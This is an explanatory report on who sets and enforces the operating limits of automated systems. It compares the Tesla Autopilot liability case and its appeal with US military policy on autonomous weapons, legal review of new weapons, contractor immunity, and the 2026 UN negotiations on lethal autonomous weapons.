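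In its defence, Tesla pointed out that the steering wheel sensor detected McGee's hands continuously for the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs saw this as part of the problem, because the sensor could not detect whether a driver was looking for a phone on the floor. They also argued that the collision warning and emergency braking should have reacted to what the car had detected.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts accepted that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, one of the experts, attributed the crash to McGee's complacency and confusion about what the system could do, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

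Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury decide. Under Florida law, an injury can have several causes if each was substantial, and the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other way the crash might have happened. The court found enough evidence that, with better safeguards, McGee would probably have been paying more attention. This is plausible, because a driver who has to steer has a strong reason not to search the floor, but nobody could test what McGee would have done.

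### Why the warnings did not settle the case

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn, because everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Judge Bloom thought the relevant question was instead whether it was obvious that drivers should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that Tesla's own publicity had made this less obvious. In 2016, Elon Musk said that radar would probably let a car on Autopilot brake to a complete stop even for an object it could not identify. There was no evidence that McGee had heard this, but the test is what would be obvious to a reasonable person, not to a particular driver.

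The evidence of public confusion was limited. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Judge Bloom called this a significant number. Even a small share of owners can mean many drivers when a product is sold to the public, but the survey also shows that most people understood that the car could not drive itself.

Judge Bloom classed the messages on the car's display as instructions, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning what could happen if they did not. In Florida, an adequate warning has to mention the serious consequences, such as injury or death. The manual mentioned them, and its wording appeared to be clear. McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat a claim that a better warning would have helped. But Tesla supplied the manual through the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that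 the warnings were hard to find there. If McGee had not read the warnings because of that format, the claim could succeed, so the judge left this question to the jury as well.

The view that a warned operator is responsible therefore depends on what counts as a warning. In Florida, a developer that wants to rely on a warning has to state the danger and put the warning where users are likely to see it. Even then, the developer may face a claim that it should have removed the danger through design.

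### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Of this, $59 million was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported.

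The jury agreed with Tesla that the driver was mainly to blame, but did not accept that this cleared the company. When a bystander is harmed, the driver's fault reduces what the manufacturer pays but does not eliminate it. If McGee himself had sued, he would have collected nothing in most states because he bore two-thirds of the fault, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not liable. The law therefore gives developers more reason to worry about misuse that endangers other people than about misuse that endangers only the driver.

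The verdict is limited as a precedent. Fortune (2025) noted that most suits of this kind against Tesla end in dismissal or settlement, and one jury's decision does not bind another. The jurors also heard about geofencing, driver monitoring, emergency braking, warnings and marketing together. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, attributes much of the punitive award to the marketing evidence. If that is right, a company that made more modest claims about a similar system might pay much less.

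Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). In its earlier motion, Tesla argued that the design was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the company had given ample warning. It also said that Judge Bloom should have kept some evidence from the jury, including Musk's statements, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car.

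According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla noted that the judge had found no bad faith before the trial, but in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an independent researcher later recovered it.

Tesla's supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026. The Chamber argues that jurors are prone to hindsight bias, especially when technology changes so fast that a feature that was rare in 2019 looks ordinary a few years later. It adds that people would learn to ignore all warnings if they were given more of them about obvious dangers. That argument is awkward for Tesla, whose defence relies partly on how many warnings it gave.

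The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they ask it to remove the punitive damages or cut them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. They argue mainly that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, addresses only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law bars them in a strict liability case if the manufacturer complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the risks, or was less to blame than someone else, and that all three apply to Tesla.

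The plaintiffs had answered most of these points before the trial. They denied asking for a perfect car, and said that Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly one". They argued that the company had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot, but put off fixing the problem until a 2023 recall so that it could keep collecting data. They cited the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing of its cars to counter the claim that the danger was obvious.

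Compliance with standards is weak evidence that Autopilot was safe, because no federal standard covered the conditions in which a Level 2 system should run, and SAE International does not present its levels as requirements. Compliance is better evidence against punitive damages. Florida's test for those damages is whether the manufacturer showed a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", which is hard to prove against a company that acted as most of its competitors did. NHTSA had also declined in 2018 to adopt the NTSB's recommendation that it verify limits on the conditions in which such systems run.

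A state court decision also helps Tesla. The family of Jeremy Banner, the driver who died at Delray Beach in March 2019, sued the company and sought punitive damages. In February 2025 a panel of the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2025) blocked the punitive claim because the family had not shown the level of negligence required. The panel, as quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", complied with industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings against misuse. A federal court applying Florida law normally follows such a decision unless it has reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. The Banner ruling came before any trial, however, while the Miami jury heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's conduct. Even so, the punitive damages look like the part of the judgment most at risk.

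If the Eleventh Circuit upholds some punitive damages, it will have to decide how much is lawful. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters say the cap should be based only on the company's own share of the compensatory damages. They also argue the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio when the compensatory damages are large.

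| Possible outcome | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | Nothing |

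The Chamber illustrates its reading with a company that is 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under Judge Bloom's approach it could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla had also asked the judge to reduce the compensation, which would have cut Tesla's share to about $23 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Florida's legislature could also change the rules for later cases. Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

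### Foreseeable use under the new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is less favourable to a manufacturer that relies on warnings. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration by a machine's user. The preamble also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

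The directive also prevents a manufacturer from paying a victim less because a third party contributed to the harm. In a case like the one in Miami, if a court found Autopilot defective, Tesla would owe the bystanders full compensation whatever McGee's share of the blame, though it could try to recover some of the money from him. Nor could Tesla escape liability by showing that most other carmakers had made the same choice, because the directive's defence based on the state of knowledge applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. However, the directive provides for compensation and not for punitive damages.

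Tesla could still argue that misuse on the scale of McGee's was unreasonable. The preamble plainly covers a lapse of concentration, such as looking away for a moment, but McGee was also speeding while on the phone, after 23 strikeouts in three months. A European court might well agree with Tesla.

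## The military view that states and commanders set the limits

The carmaker, the driver and the court in the Miami case were independent of one another, but with a weapon, a single state often tells the developer what to build, tests the system, trains its supervisors, reviews its legality and sends it into combat. Many armed forces therefore hold that the state should decide where a weapon may operate, and that commanders should set the limits for each use and answer for the results.

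One reason is that conditions in war depart from any specification. An enemy gains by pushing a weapon outside its design conditions with jamming, decoys or false signals, while cars don't normally face an opponent. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on military AI, requires systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The NTSB wants cars not to run in such conditions, but a weapon that shut down whenever the enemy did something unexpected would be easy to defeat.

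Another reason is that the law of war puts its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both depend on who is near the target on the day of the attack, which a designer working years earlier can't know. Armed forces also have authority over the people who use their weapons. A navy can order its sailors to take a course and punish them for ignoring the manual, which Ford could not do to its customers.

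Many governments support this view, although they word it differently. In 2019 the states discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's coalition partners have three differently worded policies on human judgement, all based on the same law.

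The United States also wants to stop developers from imposing limits of their own. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An American arms supplier that discovered misuse would therefore need permission to tighten a limit with a software update, which a carmaker can do on its own. The Pentagon has also adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

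### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The first major update came in January 2023, and Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, published a commentary on it. The directive sets conditions for developing and using certain weapons. It does not ban them, as Lawfare notes, although many people, including some in the Defense Department, believe it does.

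The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It is more specific in requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other relevant limits that the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

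Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles within a 10-kilometre square over the next 30 minutes. The drone may not keep searching after the 30 minutes, or chase a vehicle out of the square, without the commander's approval.

The directive therefore resembles the NTSB's position more than Tesla's, because the weapon itself has to enforce the limits. But the commander sets the area and period, which can change with every mission, and the developer supplies the means of enforcing them. This avoids one weakness of the NTSB's 2017 recommendation, which left carmakers to set their own limits, but creates another, because a commander under pressure can set a very large area.

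Time and area are also the easiest limits to enforce. A drone needs only a clock and a reliable position fix, although jamming can block the fix. "Other relevant environmental and operational constraints" might include smoke or refugees on the road, and a weapon can stop for those only if it can recognise them.

The directive also requires senior commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training. This requirement resembles the instruction in Tesla's manual to stay on highways and limited-access roads, except that the military can discipline an officer who ignores the directive.

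The directive also has rules on the matters that the NTSB and the Miami plaintiffs complained about in cars:

- **Testing:** The military must test weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. It must test again after software changes, and watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.
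- **Training:** The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do. Operators and commanders must also understand its limitations in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.
- **Interface:** The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. They must show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

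McGee, the driver in the Miami case, had no training and had not read the manual, so he would have failed the second requirement. In addition to operator training, the directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines to include human error. An operator's predictable mistake is therefore partly a design problem, as it is for the NTSB.

The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking. A weapon meant to stop incoming missiles can also get people killed if it never fires. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and the officials who set that level belong to the organisation that wants the weapon.

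### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, the officials check the limits on time and area, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the test results, the training and the legal review.

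Officials approve a weapon for particular conditions. If the military later changes the weapon's software, intended environment or intended targets so much that it falls outside that approval, the weapon has to go through both stages again. NHTSA declined to set up a comparable check for cars.

Most weapons with some automation do not need this approval. The table applies the directive's rules to some invented examples.

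| Weapon and use | Senior approval? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on one tank its operator has selected | No |
| A supervised gun that shoots down rockets fired at a staffed base | No |
| A supervised system that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No |
| A device that jams enemy radar without an operator's input | No |
| A supervised gun at the same base that selects and fires at people | Yes |
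| A drone that searches an area for any tank and attacks it | Yes |

The exemption for supervised defences covers weapons that select and attack objects, not people, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more missiles or drones than a crew could handle one by one. The weapons may defend a staffed installation or a crewed platform such as a ship. A separate exemption, added in 2023, covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and its wording does not limit it to time-critical or saturation attacks.

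The directive does not explain why these defences are exempt. The most likely reason is that a person cannot approve each shot quickly enough, and the delay may let a missile hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard. Such weapons were also familiar by 2012, as warships had carried automatic defensive guns for about 30 years. Limiting their targets to objects reduces the danger to people, and an operator can in principle stop them.

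These reasons justify letting the weapon fire without approval, but they less clearly justify exempting it from senior scrutiny. If an attack comes too fast for a person to approve each shot, it may also come too fast for the operator to notice a mistake and stop it. The exemption therefore covers the weapons whose supervisors probably have the least time to intervene. Limiting targets to objects also protects people less than it seems to, because objects such as aircraft can carry people.

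The exemption removes only the need for senior approval. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exemption without specific approval.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the process works. Lawfare notes that no weapon was known to have gone through it as of 2019, and a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The secrecy has obvious military reasons, but it means there is no equivalent of the NTSB's public reports. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive's unclear terms and its waivers, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for urgent military need. A military is most likely, when the need is urgent, to use a weapon in conditions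 nobody has tested.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy, though it may soon be replaced.

The memorandum requires rigorous testing but also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hurried update could weaken reviews and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Gallego also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would expel American forces from its territory. If that risk is real, foreseeable misuse of a weapon includes what an enemy can make it do, a problem that carmakers rarely face.

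Others want the directive to cover more. It applies to weapons, and it does not require senior approval for weapons whose operators select the targets. But software increasingly finds and recommends those targets. An operator who accepts a recommendation after a few seconds has formally selected the target, even if automation bias has made the decision almost automatic. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene.

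CSIS proposes that the directive treat software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets by directing other weapons. The proposal would not cover software that only makes recommendations. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further by extending the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who calls this a "big change".

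### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires a preliminary legal review before development for those that need senior approval.

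Reviewers ask whether a weapon is banned outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. Because the article refers to "some or all circumstances", reviewers can, for example, approve a weapon for the open sea but prohibit it near civilian air routes. Such a restriction resembles an operational design domain, except that lawyers help to set it and it reflects what is lawful as well as what works.

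The usual test is the weapon's normal or expected use at the time of the review. According to the standard commentary on the protocol, which the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 1987, a state need not foresee or analyse every possible misuse, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. For example, a soldier can shoot a prisoner with an ordinary rifle, but that is no reason to ban the rifle.

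The civilian duty looks broader because it covers some foreseeable misuse in Florida and under the new European directive. Carmakers must therefore consider drivers who look away, while a state reviewing a weapon can apparently focus on operators who follow their training.

But the difference shrinks if "expected use" means what the state expects to happen rather than what its manual prescribes. Suppose that in exercises, operators who had ten seconds to check each proposed target approved nearly all of them without looking at the supporting data. The state now knows how trained, well-meaning people use this weapon under pressure. That behaviour is normal use, even though the manual forbids it, and it has little in common with shooting a prisoner. A review that assumed careful checking would not assess the weapon as operators will use it.

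This argument seems right, and it fits the directive's definition of failure, but it may achieve less than its supporters hope. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit using the weapon, and the law of war does not prohibit every mistake. An attack on civilians whom an operator reasonably took for soldiers may be lawful. So even a reviewer who counts hasty approvals as expected use might find nothing unlawful, or only add a condition, such as a minimum time for each decision. The test in product liability law is whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, which is easier to prove.

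The protocol also has no inspectors. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. Relatively few states have said publicly that they have a formal review process.

### What remains for the developer

Under American law, makers of military equipment face far less liability than carmakers. The main authority is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. In 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during training. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000.

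The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had protected such choices from lawsuits. If victims could sue the contractor instead, the contractor would raise its prices and the government would pay in the end.

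The third condition is the main duty left to the developer. A carmaker has to warn the driver, but the contractor has to warn the government, which may then accept the risk. Tesla made a similar argument about its drivers and lost, partly because the jury could decide that the company should have removed the danger. A jury cannot decide that about a contractor that gives a full warning about a design the government specified.

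The condition also covers only dangers that the contractor actually knew about. If a company's own trials show that operators confuse two symbols on a display, it must tell the government or risk losing the defence, but it has nothing to report if it never ran the trials. A carmaker has more reason to investigate because it is liable for misuse that it could reasonably have foreseen. Government testing may make up for the contractor's weaker incentive, but only if the testing is thorough.

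The defence could be weaker for commercial AI. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the example of an official ordering stock helicopters by model number. The government has made no real choice about the escape hatch in that case, so nothing justifies protecting its maker. The June memorandum encourages agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. A company that sells the military a largely standard product might struggle to show that the government approved precise specifications for the part that failed. It is also unclear what would count as a precise specification for software that learned its behaviour from data.

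Contractors have broader legal protection in combat. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and the companies that had built parts of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed both sets of claims.

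Federal law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in time of war. The court held that this bar applied even without a formal declaration of war, and whether or not the crew had made a mistake. It read the law as reflecting a principle that armed forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against. The court also protected the manufacturers, because holding them liable would have imposed that duty indirectly.

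Bystanders therefore have the least legal recourse in war, where the danger is greatest. The Miami victims could recover damages from Tesla despite McGee's share of the blame. The passengers on Flight 655 were just as innocent, but their relatives could not get a trial on whether the design of Aegis had contributed to the shootdown. *Koohi* binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, and other courts have disagreed about how far its reasoning extends, particularly whether it covers companies that supply services.

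### Whether anyone is left responsible

Critics argue that autonomous weapons can leave nobody responsible. In an influential 2007 article, "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer for something a system did that nobody could have predicted, or the commander who could not control it, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Legal responsibility is also hard to assign. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an operator who failed to stop a mistaken attack has probably committed none. Commanders are criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but a malfunction is not such a crime. In the United States, the *Boyle* and *Koohi* decisions also protect the manufacturer and the government.

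The usual reply is that the state is responsible even if no one else is. A state answers for everything its armed forces do in an armed conflict, even when their members exceed their orders. A claimant need not show which officer, programmer or company was at fault. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that violates the law of war to pay compensation where the case demands it. The Protocol does not bind the United States, but a 1907 treaty that does has a similar rule. On this view, dividing the work between a supplier, an operator and a commander does not reduce the state's responsibility, since the state chose to combine them.

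Flight 655 shows the value and limits of this reply. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. The relatives received compensation that *Koohi* had denied them, but only because their government had pursued the claim for seven years. This was about $249,000 per victim, while the Miami jury set compensation at $129 million for one death and one serious injury.

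State responsibility also requires a breach of international law, so it may not cover a reasonable mistake. It gives no remedy to a state's own soldiers, and American law largely bars soldiers from suing their government over injuries in service. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed closing part of the gap by making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody broke the law. That would give states a financial reason to prevent predictable operator error, much as product liability does for carmakers, but states would have to agree to it first.

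## The view that weapons need fixed limits on use, set by treaty or by the supplier

A commander who sets a weapon's limits for each mission can set them too wide. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to set some limits that no commander can change. About 100 countries support binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some AI companies have tried to impose some such limits sooner by writing them into their contracts with armed forces.

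### Judging the attack before it happens

An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, called a target profile, and attacks whatever matches. The person who switches it on does not choose exactly what it will hit, or when. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, proposed using these profiles as the basis for new rules.

The law of war requires attackers to judge whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. If a weapon fires within seconds of detecting something, its supervisor can hardly make that judgement for each attack. The ICRC concludes that people must make it before they switch the weapon on. But the judgement holds only while circumstances stay the same. An officer who has found a stretch of sea empty can be less sure with each hour that it still is. In 2021 the ICRC therefore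 proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces may use such weapons.

Together, the ICRC's limits amount to an operational design domain (ODD). A car's ODD mostly describes what the machine can handle, while these limits also describe how far and for how long the human judgement behind an attack remains valid. Duration therefore matters much more for a weapon than for a car.

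Suppose a warship expects a missile attack. Its government has closed the surrounding sea, and the air above it, to civilian traffic. At 2 am the officer in charge checks that the area is empty and switches an automatic gun on, with these limits:

| Limit | Setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Objects below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres a second and heading for the ship | Firing at boats, helicopters or light aircraft |
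| Area | Within 4 km of the ship | Firing at traffic outside the closed area |
| Duration | 2 am to 6 am | Relying on a check that is out of date |
| Scale | Six engagements, then a new authorisation | Repeating the same error many times |

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 4 km in about 13 seconds. The officer can still stop the gun in that time, but most of the judgements about its use were made earlier, at 2 am.

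At 3 am a light aircraft strays into the area at 60 metres a second. The gun does not fire because the aircraft is too slow, even if the officer has not noticed it. At 4 am a friendly fighter jet flies low and fast towards the ship. The jet fits every limit set for a target, so only the officer or an identification signal can stop the gun from firing at it. If the gun killed someone, it would be operating inside its ODD, as the system was in the San Antonio crash. At 6:05 another missile arrives, and the gun fires only if the officer has checked the area again and renewed the authorisation.

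Underwater and air-defence settings are close to the easiest case for autonomy. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, observed that civilians are rarely present in them and suggested that armed forces might start with autonomy there.

Even good limits leave some checking to do during the attack. Attackers have a duty to verify each target, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Launchers are lawful targets as a category, but the attacker must still check whether the object a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari (2026) argues that nobody can fully meet this duty at the moment they switch a weapon on. In the warship example, the gun makes the last check itself by measuring speed, height and heading. That is reasonable over an empty sea, where little else flies like a missile, but a gun or drone used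 over a busy road would need a much better test.

### Which limits would really be fixed

Most of the international drafting has taken place in a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, came close to the ICRC's list. In that draft, states "should" limit the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and make sure someone can deactivate it in time.

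The draft contained no numbers, so a commander who let a drone search a whole province for a week would still have limited its area and duration. The NTSB's 2017 recommendation to carmakers had the same weakness. The draft did prohibit any use whose effects the attacker could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. That would have ruled out some very wide limits, but each state would have judged its own compliance.

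The Red Cross wants to add two limits that are more firmly fixed, because no commander could adjust them. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that react to the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. It also proposes restricting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. This would exclude objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. For example, a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops is a lawful target during the journey, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it.

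The ICRC wants the ban on targeting people mainly because wounded or surrendering soldiers are no longer lawful targets, and it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon would reliably spare them. It also expects misuse, since police forces might adopt such weapons and armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them. The usual legal review of a new weapon focuses on normal use by the state that owns it, so the ICRC is asking states to take a much broader view of what is foreseeable.

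*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters cannot support a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, but accepts that it limits when, where and how armed forces may use them. So even this argument against a ban supports something like an ODD for weapons. The ICRC's argument is also partly a prediction about machines and battlefields, which is a weak basis for a rule that applies "in all circumstances". A sealed border strip with no civilians would be a hard case for the ICRC, although a soldier could still try to surrender there.

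### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report, which is not a treaty, on 4 September 2026. The group works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a text.

It does contain a shared working description of these weapons, which states had lacked. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the description, which covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for. The warship's gun would therefore seem to count if it could kill someone, even with an officer watching. According to EJIL:Talk!, the description is difficult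 to apply to networks of sensors, software and weapons, because the parts that make up the "weapon" can change from one attack to the next and people cannot always predict which they will be. That also makes it hard to specify the conditions in which the weapon will work.

The limits themselves fared worse. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) compared the final report with a draft from June and found that these provisions had gone:

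- the prohibition on use where the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects;
- the limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself;
- the requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable;
- the clause against making, acquiring or stockpiling weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

Israel objected to the first of these, arguing that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, not foresight of the weapon's effects, because surprises are common in battle. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and only restated existing law. If Austria and the United States were both right, the deletion had no legal effect. But the deleted wording specified what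 a commander should check before switching on a weapon, which a general instruction to obey the law does not.

The argument about predictability came even closer to the idea of an ODD. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of predictability as reliably anticipating how a system will behave and perform under foreseeable conditions of use. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan seems right, because the proposed definition covered only foreseeable conditions. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relayed a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable and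 reliable" in the last 15 hours of the talks. Switzerland had already called the draft of 3 September a minimum and warned against further cuts, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Delegates also disputed the word order in the phrase "human judgement and control". The final report changed it to "control and human judgement", which can mean that only the judgement has to be human. In 2025, Pakistan had distinguished judgement, which is deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, from control, which is being able to act on that decision, for example by stopping an attack or by setting the weapon's area, duration and target characteristics. If only the judgement has to be human, the new wording would allow a machine to set its own operating limits, although the group had agreed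 in its 2023 report that states should limit target types, duration and area.

Supporters of a treaty hoped to regain some of what they had lost at the convention's review conference in November. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2027. Austria told a preparatory meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle anything, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

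On 21 November, the conference agreed to begin developing rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries have two years to propose them and that the rules could be binding or optional. The conference also left open whether the rules would include the limits that the expert group had dropped. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

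Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to Russia and the United States, which both opposed one. Russia said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must keep control but wants each state to decide how. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. Israel, another large arms producer, also opposed binding rules, according to The News International. China called for a mandate acceptable to all. Türkiye, which joined the consensus in September, put on record that the group's text created no new legal duties and should not become a step towards a treaty.

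### Enemies who do not comply, and attacks nobody foresaw

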